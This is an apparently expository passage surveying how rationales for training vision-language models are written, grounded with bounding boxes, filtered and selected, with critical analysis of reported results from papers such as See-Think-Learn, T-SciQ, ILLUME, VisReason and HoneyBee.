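A student model can also write its own rationales. Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, in *See, Think, Learn* (2026), tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two fairly small vision-language models. Given an image and a multiple-choice question, the model writes a description of the image focused on what the question is about, its reasoning, and the chosen option. The researchers keep the text only if the option is correct.

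For each question that passes, the model is given the correct answer and one wrong option at a time, and explains why that option is wrong. The researchers call these explanations negative rationales. They fine-tune the model on both kinds of rationale, leaving the correct answer out of the training prompts, and repeat the cycle six or seven times. With this prompt, LLaVA answered an average of 38.6% of questions correctly across four subjects before any of this training. At that rate, 1,000 questions with four options each would yield 386 rationales for correct answers and 1,158 negative ones in the first cycle.

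Their method differs from an older one, STaR, in how it handles questions the model gets wrong. STaR gives the model the correct answer and asks for a rationale that supports it. This brings back the weakness of generating rationales from a known answer, now with a weaker model writing them. One test question asks which animal is adapted to be camouflaged in a sandy desert. After training with STaR, LLaVA wrote a rationale that said a polar bear was camouflaged and didn't match its final answer.

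Accuracy alone would not have exposed this problem. STaR did better than See-Think-Learn on natural science (53.90% against 50.45%), though it did worse on the other three subjects. Three annotators compared pairs of rationales without knowing which method had produced each one, using 150 questions per subject that both methods had answered correctly. On average, they preferred the See-Think-Learn rationales 35% more often.

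Negative rationales account for much of the improvement in language science, raising accuracy from 48.34% to 55.92%. On commonsense questions, they raised it less, from 64.62% to 67.19%. One example suggests how they help. When trained only on rationales for correct answers, the model described a fork and knife that were not in a picture of a breakfast buffet, and it chose the wrong option. When the training set also included negative rationales, the model described the picture accurately and chose the right option.

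Self-writing offers limited improvement, because the model learns only from questions it can already answer, and its reasoning may have gaps that the label doesn't reveal. The paper's opening example asks where a bench is, with "backyard", "beach", "public park" and "courtyard" as the options. The model describes a garden with plants and bare earth, and writes that such a setting is typical of "public parks or backyards". It then correctly chooses the public park, but gives no reason to rule out the backyard.

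### Traces in large training corpora

Datasets such as HoneyBee and MMFineReason were built to supply rationales, while general training corpora mix a limited number of rationales with millions of other records. One example of such a mix is the image data for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss universities and a national computing centre.

More than half of this data comes from Innovator-VL, whose creators had removed the markers that separate the reasoning from the answer. Xu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to reformat the records and restore the reasoning traces. They kept an output only if its answer matched the original with a ROUGE-L score above 0.9. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, so this filter requires the answers to be nearly identical but does not test the trace. About 2.7 million of the 24.8 million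 Innovator-VL records, or 11%, ended up with restored reasoning.

The shares in other datasets were 22% for Nemotron-Image-Training-v3, 5% for SenseNova-SI-8M and 100% for RSRCC. About half of the 43.9 million records in the image pool for the smaller Apertus model are Innovator-VL records without a trace. Other datasets add more such records, so most of the pool trains the model to respond without written reasoning.

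A record can be regenerated without adding reasoning. For one set of image questions with template-like answers, Xu and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B write new answers of two to four sentences. They also trained a helper model on data without traces and used it to decide which text questions needed them. A question received a verified trace from a stronger model only if the helper failed it in all eight attempts; otherwise it stayed in the corpus without one. Under this rule, 88% of the questions from a large mathematics set got a trace, compared with 1% of the prompts that tested instruction following. The team had found that training on traces improved the model's mathematics but made it worse at following instructions.

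### Replacing human rationales with generated ones

The fairest way to compare human and model writers is to swap the rationales and keep everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues did this on ScienceQA with Multimodal-CoT, the small model in the caption experiment above. They first trained it on the human rationales. They then trained the same model on new rationales, written by InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, for questions with an image and by ChatGPT for the rest. They report comparable performance with the two sets.

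This is a surprisingly good result for the generated text, because InstructBLIP got only 60.5% of the image questions right when it answered them directly. A model that gets so many answers wrong is unlikely to explain them all well. The student still had the correct answers to train on, which may be why it did much better than its teachers. On this dataset, final accuracy seems to depend only loosely on who wrote the rationales.

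*T-SciQ* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger difference on the same questions, in favor of generated rationales. The teacher model, GPT-3.5, received the question, any accompanying text, the options and the correct answer, followed by "Please give me a detailed explanation." The template has no slot for the image, so for a question about a picture GPT-3.5 had to rely on the accompanying text and the answer.

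They also generated a more structured version. GPT-3.5 first wrote a one-sentence lecture on the skill that a group of questions required, then a plan, and then a numbered solution that followed the plan. ScienceQA sorts its questions into 379 skills. For each skill, the researchers compared the two versions on the validation questions and used the one that led to fewer errors in the final training set. They otherwise kept the settings of Multimodal-CoT.

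| Rationales in the training data | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 84.91% | 91.68% |
| Plain generated explanations | 85.99% | 93.44% |
| Generated with a lecture and plan | 88.56% | 94.11% |
| Better generated version for each skill | 91.75% | 96.18% |

The main reported gain for the base model is 6.84 points, but plain explanations account for only about one of them. The rest came from the structured format and the selection by skill. Neither is specific to machine writing, since people could also follow a plan, and the researchers could have included the human rationales as a third candidate for each skill.

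The baseline is uncertain too. The revised Multimodal-CoT paper reports 85.31% for the base model and 90.45% for the large one, so the overall gains remain. On social science, Wang and colleagues list 77.17% for the base model with human rationales and 91.45% with generated ones, a gain of about 14 points. That gain disappears against the revised paper's score of 92.35% with human rationales. The revised model uses different image features from the one in T-SciQ, so neither baseline is an exact match.

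ScienceQA is also a weak test of how well rationales describe images, because more than half of its questions have no images. The base student scored 87.24% with generated rationales and no image features, which is higher than its score with human rationales and the images.

Wang and colleagues think the human rationales were weak because the annotators had limited expertise and so left out background facts. Another possible explanation is that the text was school material, in which a solution can leave out facts that the pupil has just learned. A small student model isn't trained on the lesson first, so the extra facts in GPT-3.5's explanations may well help it. The errors the researchers analyzed were in skills such as reading directions on a map and identifying the Thirteen Colonies, which depend on this kind of knowledge.

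Results from See-Think-Learn vary with the model being trained. Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna took their questions from M3CoT, a dataset with human-annotated rationales, which let them train the same models on the human rationales instead.

| Student and subject | Before training, direct answering | Human rationales | Self-written rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, language science | 45.02% | 66.82% | 55.92% |
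| LLaVA, commonsense | 57.58% | 60.44% | 67.19% |
| Qwen, language science | 72.51% | 72.98% | 86.41% |
| Qwen, commonsense | 82.20% | 78.68% | 84.32% |

For Qwen, the stronger model, human rationales made almost no difference in language science and lowered accuracy in commonsense. This is plausibly because a capable model does worse when it has to imitate a different and perhaps terser way of reasoning, while its own rationales are already in a form it handles well. However, the amount of training also differed, since the self-written method ran for several cycles and included negative rationales.

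### Having people choose instead of write

A middle option is for a model to write candidates and a person to pick the good ones. *ILLUME* (Brack, Schramowski and colleagues, 2023) uses a vision-language model called MAGMA to write up to 25 rationales for each image, question and answer. It samples five at each of five temperatures, which control how varied the output is. A person marks the rationales that fit, the model trains on those, and the cycle repeats.

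For their benchmark tests, the researchers simulated the person with a program that accepted a candidate if its ROUGE-L score against an existing human explanation was at least 0.7. On VQA-X, eight rounds yielded 3,541 rationales, 12% of the number in the human training set. The researchers then used CIDEr, which measures how closely a text resembles human reference texts, to compare the model with one trained on the same number of human rationales.

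| Dataset | CIDEr with selected model rationales | Difference from the same number of human rationales | CIDEr with the full human set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 60.2 | +2.7 | 73.8 |
| ACT-X | 64.7 | −13.2 | 93.0 |

Selected rationales did about as well as human ones on VQA-X but clearly worse on ACT-X, where the untrained model produced very few acceptable candidates. Both the selection and the scoring crudely reward similarity to human wording. "He is smiling" gets a ROUGE-L score of only 0.2 against "he has a smile on his face". For a question whose answer is "giraffe", the explanation "they are standing and eating" scores 0.5, while "it has long legs and neck" scores zero.

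In a separate test, real people selected the rationales. The test used photographs that earlier raters had judged immoral, with 208 for training and 66 for testing. After two rounds, the share of test images with a satisfactory rationale rose from 14% to 67%. The test included no human-written rationales, so it shows that selection works but not how it compares with having people write the rationales. Selection also depends on the model producing rationales good enough to select, and Brack and colleagues got no satisfactory results on the logical questions of CLEVR-X.

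These experiments hold different things constant.

| Method | Same questions | Same student | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal-CoT | Yes | Yes | Two models wrote the replacements |
| T-SciQ | Yes | Yes | Structured format and selection by skill |
| See-Think-Learn | Same source, but only questions the model got right | Yes | Number of training cycles, negative rationales |
| ILLUME | Same dataset and number of records | Yes | Selection by similarity to human text |

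The Multimodal-CoT swap is the best controlled of these comparisons, and it found little difference between human and model-written rationales. The experiments that found larger gains for model-written rationales all changed something else as well.

### Cost, errors, style and licences

The main argument for model-written rationales is that they cost less. Zhang and colleagues' 193,000 rationales are around 100 tokens each, or roughly 19 million tokens in total. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, generating them would cost about $200, plus the cost of processing the images. At the $0.22 per item that VCR paid human annotators, the same number of items would cost over $42,000, and VCR's rationales are only a sentence long. The gap is wider for long reasoning traces, since a person would have to write more than 2,000 words to produce an average MMFineReason trace. Models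 that write their own rationales don't require a paid teacher, and Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna ran all their experiments with self-written rationales on a single graphics processor.

Choosing among candidates may save less time than it seems. Twenty-five explanations of the usual VQA-X length total about 215 words, which take about a minute to read, and a practised worker could write one short explanation in that time. The benefit is greater where writing a good explanation needs rare expertise but recognising one does not. Reading 25 candidates per question isn't feasible when each is a trace of thousands of tokens.

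Models usually write more complete rationales than people, who skip steps that seem obvious. GPT-4o, for example, describes the colour and border of a signpost before it gets to the arrow. Some of this detail is padding, and each extra statement about the image adds a chance of error, but readers can check the visual steps because they are written down.

Human writers therefore tend to err by leaving things out, while models tend to add details the image doesn't support. They might mention cutlery that isn't on the table, or confidently name one breed for a cat that could be any of three. Readers can often spot an omission from the rationale alone, but they have to check the image to find an invented detail. Invented details therefore take more work to catch, particularly in a dataset that nobody reads in full.

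Model-written text is also more uniform, because one teacher and one prompt produce the same layout hundreds of thousands of times. A consistent layout is easy to learn and lets a program find the answer. But relying on one teacher also spreads any recurring fault in its output through the whole dataset. Using several teachers helps. Xu and colleagues drew their verified text traces from four model families. They also found that a multilingual text dataset still contained the name of EuroLLM, the model its responses were originally used to train, so they had other models rewrite the responses.

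Licences can limit the use of both human and model-written rationales. Providers of closed models commonly forbid customers to use the output to develop competing models. A university group may never run into this condition, but a company that trains a commercial model on rationales from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 has to consider it. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by using open models as teachers and excluding restrictively licensed datasets, which left them fewer models and datasets to choose from. Having a model write the rationales also doesn't remove restrictions on the original questions, so ScienceQA's non-commercial terms would still apply if a model rewrote every explanation in it.

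## Rationales that point to parts of the image

If a teacher model adds "oats" to its list of the foods on the ChartQA chart, a text-only record doesn't show where on the chart a reader could look for the word. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rationale that mentions three people holding umbrellas without identifying which people. This leaves a program with almost nothing to check, and a reader has to search the picture to verify the claim.

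Region annotation ties a statement to a place in the image, usually with a bounding box, a rectangle given by four numbers for its left, top, right and bottom edges. If a chart has no bar for "oats", a box for it would have to land on another food's bar or on empty space, and either mistake is easy to see. The datasets below include the location in the training record, unlike VQA-X, whose outlines were not for training.

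### A record with a box

Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *Visual CoT*, print this example from their dataset, which is also called Visual-CoT.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | What appliance is to the right of the cabinet? |
| Steps | 1. Identify the cabinet. 2. Observe the area to its right. 3. Look for any appliance there. 4. Determine its name. |
| Box for the area in steps 3 and 4 | [163, 44, 206, 67] |
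| Answer | The appliance is a microwave. |

If the numbers are pixels, the box is 43 wide and 23 high. Anyone could write the four steps from the question alone, so only the box and the answer give information about this image.

Other formats give each object its own box as the reasoning mentions it. One model trained by Zhang, Deng and colleagues had to name the blue object closest to a brown chair. It wrote [131, 138, 440, 502] after "blue mug" and [0, 2, 204, 670] after "brown chair", on a scale from 0 to 1,000 along each side of the image. The two boxes overlap, so a reader can confirm that the mug and chair are close together in the picture.

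### Where the boxes come from

Existing annotations are the cheapest source of boxes. Shao and colleagues assembled 438,000 records from twelve public datasets, covering documents, charts, birds, everyday photographs and spatial relations. Several datasets already had boxes around objects, so they used the box around the object each question was about. For documents and infographics, they ran text-recognition software and boxed the words that matched the answer. The boxes cover 13.2% of the image on average.

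Only about 98,000 of the records have written steps, which GPT-4 produced from the object lists and structured questions in the GQA dataset. The rest have a box but no reasoning. *VoCoT* (2024) describes a smaller set of 80,000 records, for which the developers turned some of GQA's structured reasoning paths into sentences.

When no boxes exist, one model can propose regions and another can check them. Zhang, Deng and colleagues started from reasoning traces generated with the answer withheld. A language model listed the objects each trace relied on. SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a short phrase names, then proposed outlines for each object, and a vision-language model accepted or rejected them based on the whole image and a close-up. The vision-language model could reword the phrase and try again, but a program calculated the coordinates from the accepted outlines, so the model could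 not invent them.

This produced 19,909 traces with 107,613 location tags. The regions were added after the reasoning was written, so they show what the teacher's words refer to, not what the teacher used to reach its answer.

### VisReason and its audit

*VISREASON* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expanded the Visual-CoT records into 489,000 examples with up to four rounds of looking. In each round, a small GPT-4.1 model received the image, question and short answer, then wrote a description, a box and a reason for choosing that box. A program enlarged the box if it missed any part of the annotated target. The next round showed the model only the area inside the box, and the process stopped once the box was at most twice the target's size or after four rounds. The enlargement guarantees a usable box, but the model wrote its reason before the box was enlarged.

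VisReason-Pro is a subset of 165,000 examples that use GQA images and include depth information. One model estimated how far away each point in the photograph was, and others divided the image into objects. The researchers then ranked the objects from near to far by their median depth. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, wrote new questions that combine a relation such as "left of" with one such as "behind". Because the depths are estimated from a single photograph, they give only the approximate order of the objects, not their distances.

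People audited 2,200 examples, 200 from each of eleven sources. The answer was consistent in 99.1% of them. The box contained the target in 98.5%, largely because the program enforced this, and was tight enough in 95.0%. The rationale matched the visual evidence in 86.5%. Nearly all the mismatches were in documents and text, where the match rate was 71.9%, compared with at least 98% elsewhere. A close crop of a number in a table can leave out the column heading needed to interpret it. The audit oversampled documents, and weighting each domain by its size in the dataset raises the overall match rate to about 93%.

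### Feeding the cropped view back

A bounding box written as text adds no visual information. In another variant, the model gives coordinates in its rationale, a program crops that area, and the enlarged crop goes back to the model as a new image. This can recover details lost when the full image was shrunk to fit the visual encoder.

Shao and colleagues trained a model to do this with one crop, at an input size of 224 by 224 pixels. They then varied only the crop the model received. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

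| Crop | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.443 |
| Random area | 0.453 |
| Centre of the image | 0.490 |
| Area the model chose | 0.550 |
| Annotated area | 0.752 |

A second look in the wrong place therefore barely helped. The last row overstates what perfect locating would achieve, because the document boxes came from searching for the answer's words, and a crop around those words partly reveals the answer.

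Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VisReason and tested it both with cropping and with direct answering.

| Questions | Before training | After, with cropping | After, direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and text | 0.920 | 0.892 | 0.916 |
| Birds | 0.681 | 0.831 | 0.709 |
| General | 0.739 | 0.745 | 0.735 |
| Spatial relations | 0.598 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| All | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.769 |

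Training left accuracy about the same when the model answers directly, so the gain depends on cropping when the model is used. The gain also depends heavily on one dataset, Open Images, which is one of the three spatial sets. Accuracy on it rose from 0.498 to 0.805, while the average across the other datasets was about 0.80 both before and after training.

A second base model, InternVL-2.5-8B, showed a similar pattern after one pass through the data. Its scores rose on birds (0.747 to 0.823) and Open Images (0.502 to 0.803) but fell on GQA (0.689 to 0.549), and its average was almost unchanged (0.738 to 0.740).

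A model trained without the bird and spatial sources scored 0.602 on birds and 0.250 on Open Images, both lower than Qwen's scores before any training. The researchers conclude that the gains depend on training data from related sources. But accuracy on DocVQA also fell, from 0.964 to 0.773, even though its training data was still included, so the missing sources can't explain all of the declines.

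### Training the crop itself

A model can crop the wrong area and still answer correctly. *From Illusion to Intention* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) reports that DeepEyes, an earlier cropping model, answered 89.1% of questions correctly on V*, a test of small details in large photographs, but only 57% of its crops hit the relevant evidence. The paper's method, Visual Rationale Learning, uses annotated boxes to reward good crops during reinforcement learning.

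The final dataset keeps 8,000 of 200,000 candidate records. For some of the candidates, a model wrote questions about a captioned region without naming the object in it, and a detector supplied the bounding box. A separate check tested whether the answer was right and whether the box showed what the question was about. Filtering then removed records with very large boxes and favoured questions that the model could not solve without looking closely.

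The reward uses the overlap u between the crop and the annotated box, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Each crop earns

R = R_base · sign(u − h₀) + η · ⌊max(0, u − h₀) / Δh⌋.

A crop above the threshold h₀ receives a positive reward, one below it receives a penalty, and each further improvement of Δh adds a bonus η. With a strict threshold of 0.5, the model received so many penalties that it stopped cropping. The final version starts leniently and becomes stricter.

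| Training | Correct answers on V* | Crops that hit the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 71.4% | 28.2% |
| Reward without the crop term | 87.6% | Model stopped cropping |
| Crop reward, unfiltered data | 79.9% | 47.3% |
| Full method | 90.4% | 87.3% |

Filtering added 10.5 points to answer accuracy, while the crop reward added only 2.8. The main benefit of the crop reward is that readers can see which evidence the model looked at.

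Ordinary fine-tuning treats the digits of a coordinate as separate tokens. If the correct coordinate is 3.1, the loss may penalise 3.2 about as much as 4.1, because each differs by one token. *Thinking with Images as Continuous Actions* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with numerical visual chain of thought, a method that adds outputs that produce the four coordinates as numbers and trains them on their distance from the correct values.

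With the Visual-CoT data and training settings otherwise unchanged, average box overlap rose from 47.3% to 59.5%. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 82.2% on V* and from 66.6% to 68.6% on HR-Bench 4K, which uses very high-resolution images. The method also raised DeepEyes' accuracy on V* from 86.4% to 89.0%. Because these comparisons hold the training data fixed, they are good evidence that more precise boxes improve answers, though accuracy rose much less than box overlap did.

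### Region-linked and text-only rationales on the same questions

Zhang, Deng and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained three copies of Gemma3-4B on the same images, questions, answers and reasoning, one with no location tags, one with boxes and one with single points. Each copy went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The scores below are from runs with no reward for accurate locations.

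| Test | Before training | Text only | Boxes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 33.33% | 21.73% | 37.24% | 39.03% |
| CountQA (counting) | 9.87% | 4.30% | 10.73% | 12.34% |
| VSR (spatial) | 56.65% | 51.84% | 66.82% | 65.38% |
| EmbSpatial (spatial) | 49.13% | 20.54% | 57.62% | 60.25% |
| SpatialMQA (spatial) | 25.35% | 14.17% | 37.64% | 39.13% |
| MultihopSpatial (several spatial steps) | 22.70% | 4.79% | 34.89% | 37.03% |

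The gaps are large, but the text-only model is a poor baseline. It did worse than the untrained model on every test because its responses kept getting shorter during reinforcement learning. The tagged versions also earned a small reward for writing tags correctly, which may have kept their reasoning from getting shorter. The experiment shows that tags can stabilise this kind of training in a small model, but not how much they would add to a text-only model that had trained properly.

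*Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which the text-only model did train properly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was taught to solve mazes using directions in words, coordinates, or lines drawn on the image and fed back to the model. Each version trained on 8,000 examples, followed by up to 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. All three versions eventually solved every training maze. The version that drew on the image needed about half as many reinforcement learning steps as the one that used words, but its final performance was barely better, if at all.

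Giving only the path, with no explanation, was the format that worked best on larger, unseen mazes. This format suits mazes unusually well because the answer is already a list of positions. For a question with a short answer such as "14", removing the explanation would leave only the number.

### Small details and multi-step problems

The gains are clearest on tasks that require finding small details. In Shao and colleagues' tests, cropping raised the score on scanned receipts from 0.044 to 0.341, but it raised the score on GQA's questions about relations between objects only from 0.600 to 0.616. On HR-Bench 4K, better coordinates improved Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned model by 3.0 points at perceiving a detail and by 1.0 point at comparing several. The advantage also depends on the base model. Cropping made Qwen2.5-VL slightly worse at reading documents, which it already did well.

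Evidence on multi-step problems is weaker. With Open Images excluded, VisReason's spatial score is 0.667 before training and 0.665 after. *VistaHop* (2026) reports a larger benefit from adding a crop tool, which raised average accuracy from 13.57% to 21.96% on searches that chain several visual clues. But each step in such a search may depend on a small detail, so the tool could be providing the same benefit at each step.

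Adding more views can also reduce accuracy. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) finds that as rationales include more inserted images, removing the images and keeping the text gives equal or better accuracy. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) cites tests on several models in which removing the inserted images often changed scores very little. For those models, some of the gain credited to looking at the image again probably came from better reasoning in text or from learning the task.

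### Where box errors spread

A wrong box does the most harm when later steps depend on it. Shao and colleagues' model receives the full image alongside its single crop, which probably explains why a random crop did no worse on average than no crop. In VisReason, each new box lies inside the previous crop. If the first crop misses the target, no later box can contain it, and Li, Wang and colleagues note that their model cannot zoom back out. If each of three boxes had a 90% chance of keeping the target in view, all three would succeed only 73% of the time.

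Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Thinking with Images*, describe how a mistaken visual cue leads to mistaken reasoning, which then affects later steps. Their method estimates how reliable each cue and line of reasoning is, filters out the doubtful ones and takes a vote among the rest. An incorrect text tag is less harmful than a bad crop because the whole image stays available, but the model still reads its own false statement when it writes the next step.

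## Checking and selecting rationales

A program can compare a box with an annotated region, but most rationales have no boxes. Developers therefore usually rely on the answer-match filter, which checks only the final answer. The filter needs little enough compute to run on millions of records, but it has to treat variants such as "3$" and "3 dollars" as the same answer.

### What the answer-match filter lets through

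Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 rationales for four-option questions without seeing the answers, and 700 are sound, meaning that every statement about the image and every step is correct. Assume that the sound rationales always reach the right answer, and that the other 300 contain an error and end in a guess, which is right a quarter of the time. The filter then keeps 775 rationales, or 77.5% of the total: the 700 sound ones and 75 unsound ones that guessed correctly. Unsound rationales make up 9.7% of those it keeps.

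More generally, if a share s of the rationales is sound and an unsound one matches the label with probability g, the unsound share among those kept is

u = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g).

| Questions | Sound before filtering | Chance that an unsound rationale matches | Share kept | Unsound among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 70% | 25% | 77.5% | 9.7% |
| Yes or no | 70% | 50% | 85.0% | 17.6% |
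| Open numeric answer | 70% | 1% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| Any type, with the answer given to the teacher | 70% | 95% | 98.5% | 28.9% |
| Four options, hard for the teacher | 20% | 25% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

The 1% and 95% figures are assumptions, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. The filter works well on open numeric answers and does almost nothing when the teacher already had the answer. It is weakest on hard questions, where half of the rationales it keeps can be unsound.

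Real mistakes are less random than guesses. A teacher that loses its place on the ChartQA food chart will probably count between 12 and 16 foods. If those five totals are equally likely, an unsound count reaches 14 one time in five, and the unsound share for such questions is about 8%, far above the 0.4% in the table. When a label is wrong, the filter also discards the sound rationales and keeps only unsound ones that reach the same wrong answer.

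Extra attempts don't solve this, because they also give a guessing teacher more chances to match the label. A developer could drop questions that the teacher rarely gets right, but would lose some that it occasionally solves properly.

### Checks that read the reasoning

A stricter check has a model read the whole rationale. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DRT*, used GPT-5.1 both to write reasoning steps and to audit them. The writer did not receive the answer and was instructed to leave out any detail the image did not clearly support. The auditor received the question, the correct answer and the steps. It rejected a rationale if any claim about the image lacked visible support, any step did not follow, or the final answer was wrong. Its prompt also lists circular reasoning and use of the correct answer as a premise as grounds for rejection. The process yielded 8,936 verified rationales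 for questions with images and 5,788 for text-only problems.

Suppose such an auditor catches 80% of the unsound rationales that pass the answer check and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. By the formula above, the unsound share would fall from 9.7% to 2.3% in the four-option case and from 28.9% to about 8% in the answer-given case. These detection rates are hypothetical because the paper does not report real ones. An auditor may well do worse if it is the same model that wrote the rationales, since it is likely to misread the same part of an image in the same way.

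Xu, Guo and colleagues tested how closely different judges agree. During reinforcement learning, they used a Qwen model to compare the student's steps with verified reference steps, and they later had GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash score the same responses. Their overall scores correlated with Qwen's at about 0.94, but their counts of correctly matched steps differed from Qwen's by 1.1 to 1.7 on average, for solutions with about 7.5 reference steps. Models therefore seem to agree more on how to rank whole rationales than on individual steps. Agreement between models is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because all of them could miss the same visual error.

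Measuring text overlap takes less work but is a much cruder test. "The arrow on the green sign points to the right" shares nine of its ten words, in order, with the same sentence ending in "left", so the pair has a ROUGE-L score of 0.9. That is well above the 0.7 at which ILLUME's simulated annotator accepted a rationale. Overlap thresholds are more useful for confirming that a reformatting step left a text unchanged than for judging whether its reasoning is correct.

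Human audits give the best estimates of how many errors remain. In the VisReason audit, about one rationale in seven did not match the image, but fewer than one answer in a hundred was inconsistent. An answer check would therefore have left nearly all the faulty rationales in the data. Li, Wang and colleagues also asked whether each rationale was necessary for answering the question. Only 70.9% were necessary in the documents and text domain, compared with at least 99% in the other three.

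Auditors need a rule for handling correct answers with bad reasoning. *DeepVision-103K* (2026) has one, but its annotators applied it to a model's responses, not to training data. They examined questions that the model got right only after training and quoted evidence from the responses. They looked in the new response for a correct observation if the earlier mistake was a perception error, or for a valid chain of steps if it was a reasoning error. When they found neither, they recorded the correct answer as a guess.

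Sample size limits what an audit can establish. If the true error rate is 10%, a sample of 200 records estimates it to within about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 2,000 to within about 1.3. Even if auditors find no errors in 200 records, the true rate could be between 1% and 2%.

### Whether filtering improves the student

Fewer errors in the data should produce a better student, but filtering also shrinks the dataset. Bansal and colleagues tested both filtering and the choice of questions while building HoneyBee. One teacher, Llama-4-Scout, wrote all the rationales without seeing the answers. The questions came from six existing datasets. The researchers removed images that also appear in the test sets and capped each source at 50,000 records, though three sources had fewer.

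The students were Perception Language Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which could not write rationales about images before this training. Each was trained for five passes through the data and then tested on five benchmarks, mostly of visual mathematics and science: MathVerse, MathVista, MathVision, MMMU-Pro and We-Math. The accuracies below are averages over both students and all five benchmarks.

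| Source of questions | Records before filter | Records after filter | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 38,900 | 23,600 | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Math-LLaVA | 50,000 | 29,000 | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| R1-OneVision | 50,000 | 22,500 | 37.3% | 36.2% |
| ThinkLite-VL-Hard | 11,000 | 4,000 | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 50,000 | 27,400 | 36.3% | 35.7% |
| MMK12 | 17,600 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 35.8% |

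With the better version of each source, accuracy ranges from 36.0% for MMK12 to 40.1% for ViRL. The paper gives the gap as 11.4 "pp", but that is the relative difference. The absolute gap is 4.1 points. Size doesn't explain ViRL's lead, since its 23,600 filtered records beat 50,000 from R1-OneVision by 2.8 points. Mixing sources didn't help, as samples of 50,000 records from the best two, best four and all six sources scored between 38.2% and 38.6%.

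The answer-match filter raised accuracy for only two of the six sources. The filtered sets were also 39% to 64% smaller, and the researchers did not compare sets of equal size, so the results do not show that incorrect rationales are harmless. In the four sources where accuracy fell, losing so much data may have hurt more than cleaner data helped. Accuracy for ViRL rose even though the filter removed 39% of its records, which is better evidence for filtering than the four declines are against it.

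Most of these differences are also close to the noise. The sampling error of one student's average is roughly 0.7 points, given the number of test questions. The researchers also used the same five tests to choose the best of five saved versions of each student, which favours lucky results. A change of 0.1 or 0.2 points therefore can't be distinguished from noise, and even the gain of 1.0 on ViRL is modest evidence, though both students improved.

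On the hard questions in ThinkLite-VL-Hard, the teacher reached the label in only 36% of records. If every question had four options and the teacher guessed whenever its reasoning failed, 58% of the rationales that passed would be unsound. The real share is probably lower, because some questions may not have four options, but a step-by-step check would be most useful for sources like this one.

The researchers also fine-tuned the teacher on 50,000 HoneyBee records, and its average score on seven tests rose from 59.3% to 61.5%. The teacher had written all the rationales, so it couldn't have been learning from a stronger model. Selecting correct attempts may account for part of the gain. However, the two largest increases were on MathVision and GPQA, which have only 304 and 198 questions.

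### Selection rules that did worse than no selection

Bansal and colleagues then tried nine changes to the ViRL data. A separate experiment used half the original data with no selection rule, which makes it a useful control for the rules that discard records.

| Change to the data | Share or number of records | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 40.1% |
| Add text-only problems | More than the original | 43.1% |
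| Put a caption before each solution | Same | 41.4% |
| Draw the question into half of the images | Same | 38.8% |
| Rotate half of the images or mix in others | Same | 38.5% |
| Use half of the data, with no selection rule | 50% | 37.6% |
| Drop questions the teacher can answer without the image | 58% | 36.5% |
| Keep the longer half of the rationales | 50% | 36.4% |
| Drop questions the teacher can answer from a caption | 45% | 35.6% |
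| Rewrite half of the questions to have ten options | Same | 34.6% |
| Balance the levels of difficulty | At most 3,500 per level | 34.6% |

Keeping only the longer rationales lowers performance by 3.7 points compared with the full data. Halving the data without any selection rule lowers it by 2.5 points, so the preference for length accounts for about 1.2 points of the drop.

Dropping questions that don't need the image left more data than the plain half, but the student trained on it scored 1.1 points lower. A question that a strong teacher can answer from the text may still teach a weaker student how to reason. The rule also removes some questions that do need the image, since a teacher that can't see it will guess a quarter of the four-option ones correctly. The five tests measure accuracy in mathematics and other subjects, so they would not necessarily show whether the student had become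 more attentive to images.

The results for the two students correlated strongly across all these experiments, so a developer can probably compare selection rules on a small model before using one to train a larger model.

### Captions, text-only problems and scale

A caption-before-solution record has the student describe the image before solving the problem. This raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 3.3% that the paper labels "+3.3pp". The gain was largest on MathVerse, a test of geometry and functions, where accuracy rose from 33.7% to 37.0%. On MathVista, which has more varied images, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 59.9%.

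Accuracy depended on how the teacher wrote the caption and the solution. It was 41.4% when the teacher wrote them separately, 40.0% when it wrote both in one response, and 37.8% when it received its finished caption as extra input for the solution. A teacher that already has a caption may look less carefully at the image or repeat the caption's errors, though the experiment doesn't test either explanation. The reported gain is probably somewhat too high because it comes from the best of the three versions.

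Captions also save tokens over repeated attempts. Having the student write the caption once and reuse it for 64 solution attempts cut the total from 42,600 tokens to 24,500, with similar accuracy on MathVista. The paper reports a 73% reduction, but those token counts give 42%.

Adding text-only problems produced the largest improvement, 3.0 points on questions with images. It also raised accuracy on MATH500, a text-only mathematics test, from 39.2% to 59.7%. But the added problems made the dataset larger, and no experiment added an equal amount of image data for comparison, so part of the gain may come from training on more problems.

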